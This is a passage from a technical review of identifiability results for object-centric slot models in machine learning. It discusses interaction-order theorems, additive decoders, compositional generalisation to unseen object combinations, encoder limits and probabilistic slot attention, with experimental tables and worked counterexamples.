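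Suppose a larger slot k depends on two learned slots. Because v is invertible, one can choose entries from at least two learned slots, as many as slot k has variables, so that small changes to them move slot k in every possible direction. Brady and colleagues take these directions as new variables for slot k. In that scene, the groups of new variables from different learned slots have no third-order interaction. The assumption forbids this for every linear choice of variables, and this is the step that needs equivalent generators.

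This establishes recovery near each scene. The conditions on the support extend it to all scenes, as in the additive case.

### The earlier theorems as special cases

For n = 0, the assumption is the same as the two conditions in the 2023 theorem, compositionality and irreducibility. The generator is compositional if its slots don't interact, and irreducibility is equivalent to every equivalent generator having an order 1 interaction within each slot. Sufficient independence imposes no further restriction in this case, because every diffeomorphism satisfies it.

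The support no longer has to be convex. It can be L-shaped, for example, as when two balls are never both near the top. The new theorem instead assumes that the generator obeys interaction asymmetry for all latent values, including those that never occur in training.

In the case n = 1, if slots interact at most at order 1, the generator is additive. Brady and colleagues prove that sufficient nonlinearity, the condition used by Lachapelle and colleagues, implies both sufficient independence and the required interaction within slots. They conjecture that the converse is false.

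A small example confirms the conjecture. Let each of two objects have two variables, a and b, and its own four pixels:

(a, b, a², ab)

The second derivative with respect to b alone is zero, so sufficient nonlinearity fails. But the first derivatives and the second derivatives each have rank 2, and together they have rank 4, so sufficient independence holds. The pixels a² and ab also prevent any linear change of variables from separating a and b, as shown above. The new theorem therefore covers this generator, although the original additive theorem does not.

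The gain has limits. The earlier ball, with brightness b, height p and image b·s(p), passes the test within the slot if s′ and s″ are linearly independent and b isn't zero. But it still fails sufficient independence, because its first and second derivatives both include a multiple of s′.

### Orders above 2

The published paper, like the 2024 preprint, proves the theorem only for n = 0, 1 and 2. Brady and colleagues conjecture that the same strategy works for larger n, but say that differentiating the composed functions four or more times becomes very tedious.

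Matthes and colleagues prove a theorem for every order from 1 upwards, though they number each order one higher because they count the derivative that vanishes. The theorem guarantees recovery near each scene if the slots are irreducible and the generator satisfies separability.

A separate theorem extends local recovery to all scenes. It requires a path-connected support in which every loop can shrink to a point, and the support must stay path-connected when any single slot is held fixed. It also requires a generator that is continuous and locally one-to-one, and a decoder whose inverse can be followed continuously from image to image. Neither theorem requires f to be globally invertible. Matthes and colleagues say that computing the higher derivatives isn't feasible in practice, so their result doesn't provide a training method.

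### What a bounded order can express

Brady and colleagues also determine what these generators look like. On the full latent space, slots interact at most at order n, with n at least 1, exactly when

f(z) = Σₖ fₖ(zₖ) + Σ_α c_α z^α

Each z^α is a product of powers of latent variables from at least two slots, with total degree at most n, and each c_α is a fixed image. The functions fₖ can be arbitrarily complicated, so the formula restricts only interactions between objects. For n = 1 no products remain, and the generator is additive. Their result about unseen combinations of objects, covered in the next section, uses the same formula.

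For two balls with heights z₁ and z₂, an order 2 image has the form

f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + z₁z₂c

where c is a single fixed picture. If c shows a glow on the floor, the brightness of the glow can depend on both heights, but the glow can't move.

This makes even the cylinder and the cube difficult. If the cylinder has brightness b and the cube has position p, the reflection can be written as b·s(p), where s(p) is the image of the reflecting patch when the cube is at p. Order 2 requires s(p) to change linearly with p, but a patch moving across the image makes each pixel brighten and then darken. Polynomials of high enough degree can approximate this movement arbitrarily closely over a limited range of positions, but a higher degree needs a higher n, which also requires more complexity within every object. A later section considers whether occlusion fits any finite order.

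A limited range is necessary in any case. Brady and colleagues let the latents take all real values, but the value of a pixel has a maximum and a minimum. In the order 2 example,

f(z₁, z₂) − f(z₁, 0) − f(0, z₂) + f(0, 0) = z₁z₂c

The left side stays bounded, but the right side grows without limit unless c is zero. So if pixels are bounded and latents are unbounded, every generator of finite order is additive. The local part of the proof still works when the latents have a limited range, because it compares derivatives at one scene at a time.

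Interactions between objects also reduce the ambiguity inside a slot. Suppose a pixel equals z₁z₂, with z₁ positive, and a learned slot stores ẑ₁ = log z₁. The decoder would then have to compute exp(ẑ₁)z₂, which has no finite order. If the decoder has order 2, the slot can only store z₁ up to scale and shift. By the same reasoning, whether a generator has order 2 depends on how one parameterizes each slot's latents, but whether it is compositional or additive does not.

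### A Transformer with two penalties

The theorem requires an invertible model with limited interaction between slots. Building the decoder directly from the general formula would enforce the limit, but Brady and colleagues struggled to train such decoders even on toy data. Penalising high-order derivatives takes too much computation for images, and n is usually unknown. They therefore train a Transformer autoencoder and push the interaction between its slots towards a minimum.

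In the decoder, each pixel l has a query vector computed from its coordinates, and each slot k has a key vector and a value vector. A softmax across slots turns the match between query and key into an attention weight A_lk. The decoder averages the slots' value vectors with these weights, and a small network turns the average into a colour. The full decoder has two such attention layers.

The training loss is

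reconstruction error + α Σ_l Σ_{j<k} A_lj A_lk + β·KL

The middle term is the attention penalty. A pixel that divides its attention equally between two slots adds 0.25, a pixel with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 adds 0.09, and a pixel that attends to only one slot adds nothing.

The KL term, taken from the variational autoencoder, limits the code's capacity. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code, and the term measures how far the resulting distribution is from a fixed prior. A number that carries no information can match the prior exactly, which makes its contribution to the term zero, so minimizing the term encourages the model to leave spare numbers empty. The term is necessary because the model's slots are much larger than the objects require.

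### Results on Sprites and CLEVR6

Brady and colleagues trained the model on Sprites, which has two to four flat shapes on a black background, and on CLEVR6, whose objects cast shadows and reflect one another. Sprites objects rarely overlap, so they hardly interact. The model had five slots of 32 numbers on Sprites and seven slots of 64 on CLEVR6, and both penalties had a weight of 0.05. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each percentage score over three random seeds. J-ARI measures whether the slot with the most influence on each pixel matches the true object, and JIS measures how dominant that slot is.

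| Encoder and decoder | Penalties | J-ARI, Sprites | J-ARI, CLEVR6 | JIS, Sprites | JIS, CLEVR6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, separate-slot decoder | none | 89.3 ± 1.5 | 97.0 ± 0.2 | 91.4 ± 0.8 | 95.3 ± 0.7 |
| Slot Attention, Transformer | none | 90.1 ± 1.4 | 95.5 ± 1.0 | 73.6 ± 1.5 | 63.1 ± 1.0 |
| Transformer, Transformer | none | 80.5 ± 4.1 | 92.7 ± 3.3 | 57.0 ± 8.0 | 54.8 ± 3.5 |
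| Transformer, Transformer | attention | 82.8 ± 3.6 | 79.2 ± 12.8 | 73.8 ± 4.0 | 51.6 ± 5.9 |
| Transformer, Transformer | KL | 92.6 ± 2.0 | 96.6 ± 0.3 | 92.8 ± 0.9 | 80.3 ± 0.4 |
| Transformer, Transformer | both | 93.7 ± 0.6 | 96.5 ± 0.4 | 95.0 ± 1.7 | 83.8 ± 1.1 |

With both penalties, JIS rose from 57.0 to 95.0 on Sprites and from 54.8 to 83.8 on CLEVR6. A general Transformer without Slot Attention can therefore learn to represent objects separately.

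Most of the improvement came from the KL term, however. Used alone, it raised JIS to 92.8 on Sprites and 80.3 on CLEVR6, and adding the attention penalty raised JIS by only another 2.2 and 3.5 points. The attention penalty alone helped on Sprites, but on CLEVR6 it lowered the mean of both scores, and J-ARI varied widely between seeds. Brady and colleagues found that the KL term also reduces the attention penalty during training, even when the loss doesn't include that penalty. This may explain part of the KL term's effect, but it also makes the results weak evidence for penalising interactions directly.

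The separate-slot decoder had the highest scores on CLEVR6, with a JIS of 95.3, but it didn't draw the reflections between objects, while the regularised Transformer did. J-ARI and JIS don't penalise the omission because they measure which slots influence a pixel, not whether its colour is right. The slots may still be correct, because the cylinder and the cube together determine the reflection, and a model can record both objects correctly without drawing it. But its reconstruction is then imperfect, so the theorem no longer applies.

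The Transformer's lower JIS is also hard to interpret. A pixel may respond to two slots because the decoder is drawing a reflection, or because both slots encode the same object. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't distinguish these cases.

A further test used CLEVRTex, which has three to ten textured objects on complex backgrounds. The models reconstructed features from a pretrained vision network instead of pixels, and the penalties needed a new weight of 0.1. The regularised Transformer had a J-ARI of 95.9, compared with 81.4 without penalties and 92.8 for Slot Attention with a separate-slot decoder. Its JIS was 65.4, compared with 50.9 without penalties and 84.3 for Slot Attention. The 84.3 isn't strictly comparable because it was calculated from the decoder's masks, as computing the decoder's derivatives took too much computation.

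### Where the method departs from the theorem

The theorem requires learned slots of the correct size. The KL term discourages the model from using more numbers than it needs in total, but it doesn't control how the model distributes them across slots. One large slot could therefore hold several objects without a larger penalty, although Brady and colleagues did not see this in their experiments. The KL term also favours statistically independent numbers. The theorem allows any dependence between the true latents, but when that dependence is strong, the KL term could lead to worse solutions.

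The attention penalty discourages any pixel from depending on two slots, which pushes the decoder towards order 0, even on CLEVR6, where reflections require a higher order. The weight α determines how much interaction remains. The penalty doesn't correspond to a particular n, and Brady and colleagues note that it has no direct link to higher-order interactions, so it doesn't directly distinguish a pixel equal to z₁ + z₂ from one equal to z₁z₂.

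The number of objects also varied between images, but the theorem assumes a fixed number of slots, all in use. Although training used no labels, Brady and colleagues used J-ARI and JIS scores on validation images to choose which models to test, and J-ARI requires the true masks.

No experiment in the paper tests the order 2 theorem on data that satisfy its assumptions. A direct test would need a generator with known product terms between slots and a decoder limited to order 2, a kind that proved hard to train.

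## Recovering objects in combinations never seen in training

The theorems so far concern images like those in the training set, but people often hope that slot models will also recover objects in new combinations. For example, a model that has seen a red ball near the top of some images and a blue ball near the top of others should also recover both balls when they appear near the top of the same image. This needs a separate proof, because a model can separate the objects in every training image and still fail on a new combination.

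### Old values in new combinations

Lachapelle and colleagues define the new combinations through the Cartesian-product extension of the training support. Write 𝒵ₖ for the set of values that slot k takes somewhere in training. The extension is

𝒵₁ × 𝒵₂ × … × 𝒵_K

which contains every way of combining those values. Suppose each ball's height lies between 0 and 1, and training never shows both balls above 0.5. The support is L-shaped, but each ball still reaches every height in some image, so the extension is the whole square. It doesn't include a ball above height 1 or, if every ball in training was red or blue, a green ball.

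Recovery on the support doesn't imply recovery on the extension. Consider the decoder

f̂(z₁, z₂) = f(z₁, z₂) + s(z₁)s(z₂)c

where c is any fixed picture, and s(t) is zero up to t = 0.5 and (t − 0.5)³ above that. Every training image has at least one ball in the lower half, so the extra term is always zero in training. The model reconstructs every image perfectly, and each slot holds the height of one ball. But when both balls are in the upper half, the decoder draws c on top of them. More images from the same support would never reveal the fault. The encoder has the same freedom, since no training image determines its output for two high balls.

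### Why additive decoders draw new combinations correctly

Requiring additivity is one way to exclude the faulty decoder, which isn't additive because s(z₁)s(z₂) is a product of functions of different slots. Lachapelle and colleagues' Corollary 3 states that, under the conditions of their global recovery theorem, the learned decoder matches the true generator on the whole extension. The proof uses the theorem's result that each slot's image matches the image of one true object, up to constants that sum to zero. This match holds for every value the slot takes in training, whatever the other slots contain. When the slot images are added for a new combination of these values, the constants cancel, so the decoder draws exactly the image that the true generator would.

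Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on ScalarLatents, a dataset of two balls that move up and down in separate columns. They drew the first ball's height uniformly between 0 and 1. If that height was at most 0.5, the second ball could have any height. Otherwise, it had to stay in the lower half. They trained the models on 20,000 images and tested them on images with both balls in the upper half. The table gives the mean Latent Matching Score and its standard error, in per cent, over ten random seeds.

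| Decoder | Combinations from training | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6 ± 5.2 | 73.7 ± 4.6 |
| Additive | 91.5 ± 3.6 | 89.5 ± 5.0 |

The additive model did almost as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. On new combinations it beat the ordinary model by 15.8 points, a little more than twice the standard error of the difference, so the evidence is fairly good but not overwhelming. Most of the spread comes from a few seeds that gave poor results.

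The score measures how well the encoder works on new images, which the corollary doesn't cover. To test the decoder, Lachapelle and colleagues took evenly spaced values of each learned number and decoded every pair. The median additive model produced correct images with both balls in the upper half, while even the best ordinary model produced poor images there. In the worst additive run, the learned codes split into separate pieces, although the true heights form a connected set, and the decoder produced incorrect images for the new combinations.

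### Combinations that aren't possible scenes

Some combinations in the extension can't exist. Lachapelle and colleagues give the example of two balls on a line, at positions z₁ and z₂. If training includes the scenes (1, 2) and (2, 1), the extension includes (1, 1), with both balls in the same place. An additive decoder still produces an image for this code by adding the two single-ball pictures, so a red ball and a blue ball on a black background would merge into one magenta ball. The corollary therefore guarantees sensible new images only if every combination in the extension is a possible scene.

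The recovery theorem would already fail in this example, because it requires a connected support. Balls on a line can't pass through each other, so the scenes with the red ball on the left and those with it on the right form two disconnected sets. Balls that move in a plane can go around each other, so their support can be connected, but the extension still contains scenes with both balls in the same place.

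### Why the encoder can still fail

Wiedemer and colleagues asked when the whole autoencoder works on new combinations. They call a set of training scenes slot-supported if every slot takes all its possible values somewhere in the set. A model generalises compositionally if it slot-identifies the objects both on the training set and on the full set of combinations.

By their Theorem 2, an additive decoder draws every new combination correctly if the true generator is compositional and the model has recovered the slots in training. The argument is similar to that of Corollary 3, but the generator must now be compositional on the full set of combinations. In the earlier example of two balls in one column, with red always two to three units above blue, a model can recover the slots on the training scenes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it will draw new combinations correctly, because some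 of them put the balls in the same place.

Wiedemer and colleagues say that a slot-supported set can be as thin as a curve on which each slot takes every value exactly once. Theorem 2 doesn't hold for such a set. Suppose the red and blue balls always have the same height in training. An additive decoder could add g(z₁)c to the red ball's picture and subtract g(z₂)c from the blue ball's, where g is any smooth function. These changes cancel in every training image, but not when the heights differ. If training lets the heights differ even slightly, one ball can move while the other stays still, and the changes then increase the reconstruction error. Corollary 3 avoids this problem because it requires a regularly closed support, which excludes curves.

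The encoder may fail on new combinations of objects even when the decoder is correct. The decoder's form determines its output for new codes, but the encoder is an ordinary network, and reconstruction only forces it to invert the decoder on training images. For an image with both balls high, it could output the code for two low balls. In experiments, Wiedemer and colleagues found that the additive decoder had a low error across the whole latent space, while the full autoencoder had a high error outside the training region.

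### Training the encoder on recombined slots

Their remedy uses the decoder to make the missing training images. The compositional consistency loss is

L_cons = E‖ĝ(f̂(z′)) − z′‖²

where z′ is a new combination of slots. In practice, the method

1. encodes two training images,
2. builds z′ by choosing each slot at random from one image or the other,
3. decodes z′ into a new image, and
4. encodes that image again and penalises the distance to z′, after matching the slots with the Hungarian algorithm.

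With two slots, half of the draws take both slots from the same image and so produce nothing new, but this share falls quickly as the number of slots grows.

Theorem 3 combines the parts. It assumes a convex, slot-supported training set and a generator that is compositional and irreducible for all combinations. The decoder must be additive, and compositional on the training codes. If the reconstruction and consistency losses are both zero, the autoencoder generalises compositionally. The last step takes one line. For a new scene z with correct code z′, the decoder satisfies f̂(z′) = f(z), so zero consistency loss gives

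ĝ(f(z)) = ĝ(f̂(z′)) = z′

This works only because the decoder already draws new combinations correctly. With the faulty decoder from the start of this section, the same loss would train the encoder on images with c drawn over the balls.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theorem on images of two objects on a black background, rendered with Spriteworld. The objects varied continuously in position, size and colour, each had one of several shapes, and neither covered the other. The training latents came from a diagonal strip, so the two objects tended to have similar properties. The researchers trained an additive autoencoder on reconstruction alone for 100 epochs, then on both losses for 200 more. It recovered the objects in new combinations best when both losses were lowest. The compositional contrast also fell during training, although the loss didn't include it. The setup departs slightly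 from the theorem's assumptions, because a discrete shape variable can't have a convex support.

They then changed Slot Attention one step at a time. The standard model blends the slots with a softmax, so a slot's share of a pixel depends on the other slots. Replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each slot makes the decoder additive. The final change gave the slots fixed starting values instead of random ones. The table shows R² on new combinations, with the spread across runs. On familiar combinations, every version scored 0.99 on both measures.

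| Slot Attention model | Recovery of slots | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 ± 0.09 | 0.71 ± 0.02 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 0.72 ± 0.02 |
| Additive decoder and consistency loss | 0.92 ± 0.03 | 0.79 ± 0.07 |
| The same with fixed starting values | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |

The standard model looks almost perfect when tested only on familiar combinations. Making the decoder additive hardly changed either score, which fits the theory, since both scores also depend on the encoder. The consistency loss accounts for most of the improvement in recovery. Fixed starting values mainly improved reconstruction, perhaps because a randomly started encoder gives a different code each time it sees the same image and so can't match z′ exactly. But Wiedemer and colleagues didn't try the consistency loss with the standard softmax decoder, so we can't tell from the table whether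 additivity was necessary.

They also point out that random recombination can produce implausible images in richer scenes. If one slot holds the background, for example, z′ may contain two backgrounds. Training the encoder on such images uses capacity on scenes that never occur, so they call for a better way to choose combinations.

### New combinations of objects that interact

An additive decoder can't render a reflection whose strength depends on two objects. *Interaction Asymmetry*, by Brady and colleagues, extends the result to some interactions of this kind. Theorem 4.4 assumes that the true generator and the learned decoder are both diffeomorphisms with three continuous derivatives, and that interactions between their slots have order at most n, for n = 0, 1 or 2. These limits must hold for all latent values, including those that never occur in training. If the support is regularly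 closed and the decoder has recovered the slots there, it also recovers them on the Cartesian-product extension.

The proof relies on the polynomial form of these interactions. For the earlier order 2 image of two balls, f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + z₁z₂c, the response to the first ball's height is

∂f/∂z₁ = f₁′(z₁) + z₂c

For a fixed z₁, this response is a straight line in z₂, so knowing it on a short stretch determines it everywhere. Suppose no training image has both balls above 0.5. When the first ball is at 0.8, the training images then include the second ball only between 0 and 0.5. If some pixel's response is 3 when z₂ is 0 and 4 when z₂ is 0.5, it must be 4.8 when z₂ is 0.9. To get the new image at (0.8, 0.9), one starts from a training scene such as (0.2, 0.9) and adds up the responses as the first ball rises to 0.8.

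With an additive image, the response doesn't depend on z₂, so one can reuse the value from training. Extending a line can magnify errors. If the responses at 0 and 0.5 were wrong by 0.1 in opposite directions, the predicted response at 0.9 would be wrong by 0.26. The theorem assumes exact recovery and gives no bound on such errors. The experiments in *Interaction Asymmetry* tested only the separation of objects, so they provide no evidence about new combinations.

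### Why the encoder's structure is harder to impose

If the decoder can generalise because of its form, perhaps an encoder with a suitable form could too, without needing a decoder. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility. The paper calls a method generative if it finds the slots by inverting a learned decoder, and non-generative if an encoder computes them directly. An autoencoder is generative on its training images, where the encoder has learned to invert the decoder. On new combinations, it is non-generative unless some further step makes the encoder invert the decoder there.

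The analysis assumes that images come from the class of generators described by the formula in *Interaction Asymmetry*. A decoder must therefore follow the earlier rule about which mixed derivatives must be zero, which is the same for every dataset. One can build this rule into the network or penalise violations, even at codes for unseen combinations, because those codes are known from the extension.

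The matching rule for an encoder g follows from differentiating g(f(z)) = z twice. If each slot holds a single number, this gives, for every slot s,

Dfᵀ · D²gₛ · Df + Σₖ (∂gₛ/∂xₖ) D²fₖ = 0

where D and D² stand for the matrices of first and second derivatives. For an additive generator, each D²fₖ is diagonal, so the first term must be diagonal too. If an image had exactly as many numbers as the scene has latent variables, Df would be the inverse of Dg. The rule would then involve only the encoder, and training could enforce it.

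Real images have far more pixels than latent variables, and then Dg no longer determines Df. A small additive generator shows the problem:

f(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁² + z₂²)

Every image this generator can produce satisfies x₃ = x₁² + x₂². One correct encoder outputs (x₁, x₂). Another outputs (x₁ + 5(x₃ − x₁² − x₂²), x₂), which gives the same answer on these images because the added term is zero. The two encoders still have different derivatives, so a simple rule about derivatives could accept one and reject the other.

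Theorem 3.2 applies when the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of latent variables. For any image, any symmetric matrices of second derivatives and almost any matrix of first derivatives, some generator in the class has an inverse with exactly those derivatives at that image. So a learner can't recognise a suitable encoder from its first and second derivatives at a single image. For 30 latent variables, the theorem needs 27,000 pixel values, which is more than a 64 by 64 colour image has but far fewer than the 150,528 in a 224 by 224 one. Brady and colleagues suggest, from counting equations and unknowns, that about 465 would be enough.

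The rule still applies to the directions in which the image can change as the scene changes (the tangent space). These directions differ from image to image, and they are unknown for combinations never seen in training. A learned decoder could supply them, but then the method would still depend on a decoder.

Choosing an architecture for the encoder doesn't easily solve the problem either. For the simpler case with as many pixels as latents, Brady and colleagues prove that any family of encoders that contains the inverses of all additive generators and is closed under addition can approximate every continuous function. Restricting the encoder to such a family therefore doesn't favor the right answer. For instance, the functions (x₁ − x₂ᵏ, x₂) and (−x₁ − x₂ᵏ, −x₂) are both inverses of additive generators. Their sum is (−2x₂ᵏ, 0), and sums like this generate all polynomials. Networks of a fixed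 size aren't closed under addition, so the result applies more directly to very wide networks.

Compositional generators are an exception because they have an inverse in which each pixel influences at most one slot. This gives the encoder a simple structure too, although we don't know in advance which pixels belong to which slot.

None of this proves that a trained encoder must fail on new combinations. Training might find the right encoder without any explicit rule.

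### Tests with animals and backgrounds

To find out, Brady and colleagues used PUG, a collection of 43,520 photorealistic computer-generated images. Each shows two animals, from 32 kinds, on one of ten backgrounds, and the animals can have five colours or textures. The researchers divided the images in three ways:

- PUG-Background tests new pairings of animal and background, such as a penguin in a desert, with 11,520 images for training and 32,000 for testing.
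- PUG-Texture tests new pairings of animal and texture, such as a blue elephant, with 27,520 for training and 16,000 for testing.
- PUG-Object tests new pairs of animals, with 21,760 images for each purpose.

The encoders combined a Vision Transformer, which processes the image as a grid of patches, with a module that produced three slots. Some learned from labels, and others without them as part of an autoencoder. A linear classifier, trained on slots from the training images, then predicted the two animals and the background. A prediction counted as correct only if all three labels were right. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for encoders trained from scratch.

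| Slot module and training | New backgrounds | New textures | New animal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, labels | 0.002 | 53.2 | 98.0 |
| Transformer, labels | 0.008 | 64.8 | 95.9 |
| Transformer, no labels | 7.9 | 56.3 | 99.9 |

On familiar combinations, every model scored at least 99.8 per cent. On new backgrounds, the models trained with labels got at most about three of the 32,000 images right. Random guessing would get more right, roughly 0.02 per cent, so these models had probably learned to infer the animals partly from the background, or the background from the animals.

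The near-perfect scores on new animal pairs fit the theory, because the animals never cover each other, which gives the encoder's task the simpler structure. An animal does cover part of the background, but PUG-Background also had only about half as many training images as PUG-Object, so the amount of data could explain part of the difference.

The theorems don't cover the texture test. Each slot represents either a whole animal, including its texture, or a background. A blue elephant is therefore a new value of one slot, whereas the Cartesian-product extension contains only new combinations of values seen in training.

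### Gains from replay and search

Brady and colleagues tried two ways of making the unsupervised model invert its decoder on new images. Generative replay trains the encoder on images that the decoder generates from recombined slots, as in the consistency loss of Wiedemer and colleagues. Search starts with the encoder's slots for a single new image and adjusts them by gradient descent until the decoder reproduces the image as closely as possible.

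On new backgrounds, replay raised accuracy from 7.9 to 83.4 per cent without any additional images, and search improved it further. Replay couldn't help with new textures, because shuffling whole animals never produces one with a new texture, such as a blue elephant. Search helped with new textures for every encoder tested.

These gains show that a decoder can be useful, but not all of them come from the structure in the theory. When the researchers removed the penalty on interactions between slots and let image patches influence one another in the decoder, replay still reached 78.5 per cent, so the restriction on the decoder added only about five points. Having slots mattered more in another test, where search improved a slot-based decoder much more than a convolutional decoder that drew the image from one undivided vector.

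Search also used information from the labels, because it minimised the classifier's uncertainty as well as the reconstruction error. This pushed the slots towards values the classifier was trained on. The paper doesn't report how search performs without the uncertainty term, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from inverting the decoder.

Both methods need extra computation. A training step took about 55 milliseconds for a small encoder trained with labels and 366 milliseconds for the full autoencoder. A search of 750 steps, at 215 milliseconds each, takes about 160 seconds for a batch of 32 images, or five seconds per image, while an encoder alone needs a single pass. Replay adds computation only during training.

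Brady and colleagues also list limits on the theory. It covers only one class of generators, and for other classes, an encoder might need less structure. Scenes with reflections, complicated shadows or objects that hide each other may not fit the class. The experiments used simple synthetic scenes because a proper test requires knowing every object and property in each image, and real photographs don't come with that information.

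### The case for encoders trained at scale

The strongest argument for using an encoder alone is that large ones already work well. Brady and colleagues replaced the encoder trained from scratch with several pretrained vision models. Those pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, did better on new backgrounds than the encoder trained from scratch, and models with larger pretraining sets, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2, did better still. The trend was similar but weaker for new textures. Someone who already has a good pretrained model may therefore get reliable slots for new combinations without replay or search.

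This doesn't contradict the theory, which implies only that the right structure is hard to impose on an encoder by design. Brady and colleagues suggest that pretraining starts the encoder at a point from which training reaches only solutions that generalise. The large datasets may instead contain many of the test combinations, or similar ones, so that a penguin in a desert is no longer new to the model. The pretrained models also differed in architecture and training method as well as in the amount of data, so measuring the effect of scale would require varying only the data. Brady and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

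## Assumptions on the slot encoder, the distribution of slots and observed changes

The theorems covered so far restrict how the generator turns objects into pixels. Some researchers instead make assumptions about how the slots are distributed, or train on pairs of images that differ by one small change. These approaches allow decoders in which any slot can influence any pixel, or recover more detail than which object is which, but they place stronger requirements on the data.

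### Slots as clusters of features

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Mixture Module* (2023) describes Slot Attention as a learnable version of k-means, a clustering method that alternates between assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. A Gaussian mixture generalises k-means by also giving each cluster its own spread and its own share of the points.

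In *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024) built a slot encoder on the full mixture. They wanted to avoid the compositional contrast, which they estimate needs at least 125 gigabytes of GPU memory for a network with only 500,000 weights.

As in ordinary Slot Attention, a network first turns the image into N feature vectors. Learned matrices turn each of these into a key kₙ, used for matching, and a value vₙ, used for content. Slot k has a mean μₖ, a variance σₖ² for each entry and a weight πₖ. The means start at random, the variances at 1 and the weights at 1/K. Each round then has two steps:

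1. Compute each slot's share of each feature, Aₙₖ = πₖ N(kₙ; W_q μₖ, σₖ²) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(kₙ; W_q μⱼ, σⱼ²), where N is the Gaussian density and W_q is a learned matrix.
2. Set each slot's mean and variance to the weighted mean and variance of the values, and its weight to its average share.

This is expectation maximisation, the standard way to fit a mixture, although the learned matrices make the updates inexact.

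Suppose the features are single numbers and two equally weighted slots have means 0 and 4, both with variance 1. A feature at 1 is then assigned 98 per cent to the first slot. If the second slot's variance is 9 instead, its share of that feature rises from 2 to 25 per cent. A slot for a varied background can therefore be assigned much more of the features far from its mean.

The weights also show which slots are unused, because an unused slot's weight falls towards zero. Kori and colleagues used this to count the slots an image needs, with a mean error of 1.03 on CLEVR and 0.58 on ObjectsRoom, a collection of simple rendered rooms.

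After training, they average the mixtures of all M images:

q(z) = (1/M) Σᵢ Σₖ πᵢₖ N(z; μᵢₖ, σᵢₖ²)

The result is again a Gaussian mixture, with MK components. It is the distribution the theorem requires, and one can sample slots from it to compose new scenes.

### The mixture theorem

The theorem requires the decoder to be piecewise affine and weakly injective. Piecewise affine means that the space of codes divides into regions, on each of which the decoder is a linear map plus a shift. Networks with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small positive number, have this form. Weakly injective means that, for at least one image, every image near it must come from exactly one code, and that the set of images that come from infinitely many codes must have measure zero. The decoder doesn't have to be additive.

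The proof joins the K slots of an image into one long vector s. Since the slots can come in any order, the K Gaussians have K! equally likely arrangements, so s follows a mixture with K! components (six for three slots). Averaging over M images gives a mixture with at most M·K! components, which is still finite.

Kori and colleagues then use results from Kivva and colleagues (2022). Suppose two models produce the same distribution of images. Near some image, both decoders are invertible and affine, so within a small ball the two mixtures agree after an affine change of variables. Two finite Gaussian mixtures that agree on a small ball agree everywhere, much as a short piece of a parabola determines the whole curve. An affine map therefore relates the codes of the two models.

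This excludes the curved recoding of the balls' heights in the impossibility proof of Locatello and colleagues. But the 45-degree rotation of the two balls is affine, so Kori and colleagues must also prove that the map doesn't mix slots. According to their theorem, the slots of one model equal those of the other after reordering and an affine map applied to each slot separately. They prove only that the map on the long vector is affine, and assert without proof that it doesn't mix slots.

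A small example shows that this step can fail. Let each slot hold a ball's colour and height. The colour is Gaussian with mean 5 for the red ball and −5 for the blue one, both heights have mean 0, and every variance is 1. The mixture for the long vector has two components, with means (5, 0, −5, 0) and (−5, 0, 5, 0). Now keep the colours and replace the heights h₁ and h₂ with

(h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₂ − h₁)/√2

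The rotation does not change the mixture, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation is still piecewise affine and weakly injective. Both models meet the theorem's conditions, yet each slot of the second model depends on the heights of both balls.

If the heights had variances of 1 and 4, the rotated heights would have a covariance of 1.5 or −1.5 within each component. The model requires different slots to be uncorrelated within a component, so it would rule out this rotation. An extra condition on the variances might therefore repair the theorem.

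The argument also requires the two models' images to match exactly. A piecewise affine decoder with enough pieces can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, including a decoder that uses the curved recoding. The two models would then produce almost the same images from codes that aren't related by an affine map.

### Agreement between models and agreement with the scene

Even with the gap repaired, the theorem compares two models from the same family. Connecting slots with true objects requires the assumption that the real scenes also come from that family. The vectors of true object properties must follow a mixture of the required form, with one Gaussian vector per object, and the true generator must be piecewise affine and weakly injective. Without this assumption, two trained models could agree perfectly while both divide the scene incorrectly. Kori and colleagues leave out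 irreducibility, so no other condition specifies which properties belong to the same object.

Their main experiments also measure agreement between runs. The slot mean correlation coefficient (SMCC) matches the slots of two runs, fits an affine map between them and averages the correlations between corresponding entries. Runs that all mixed the same objects in the same way would score 1, so a high SMCC doesn't show that each slot represents a single object.

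The first test used points in a plane, drawn from five Gaussian clusters that each stood for a kind of object. Each of the 1,000 examples contained 128 points from each of three clusters. Across five runs, the averaged mixtures looked like rotated, shifted, skewed or flipped copies of one another. The SMCC was 0.93, but R² was 0.50. Since 0.93 squared is 0.86, not 0.50, the two scores evidently measure agreement in different ways.

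For CLEVR and ObjectsRoom, Kori and colleagues didn't have the true object properties, so they compared runs with different seeds. The table gives the SMCC for decoders that draw each slot separately and for ordinary convolutional decoders.

| Slot module | Decoder | CLEVR | ObjectsRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | separate slots | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.66 ± 0.01 |
| Slot Attention | convolutional | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 0.48 ± 0.02 |
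| Probabilistic | separate slots | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.00 |
| Probabilistic | convolutional | 0.56 ± 0.05 | 0.44 ± 0.03 |

With separate-slot decoders, the probabilistic module improved agreement modestly, but all the scores fell far short of the perfect agreement the theorem predicts. The masks hardly changed: foreground ARI on CLEVR was 0.95 for the probabilistic module and 0.96 for Slot Attention.

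The theorem doesn't require an additive decoder, but the choice of decoder still mattered a great deal. On ObjectsRoom, the probabilistic module with a convolutional decoder did slightly worse than Slot Attention with the same kind of decoder. A Transformer decoder did better, reaching 0.73 on CLEVR. Decoders that let slots interact can therefore give fairly consistent slots, but the mixture alone doesn't ensure consistency.

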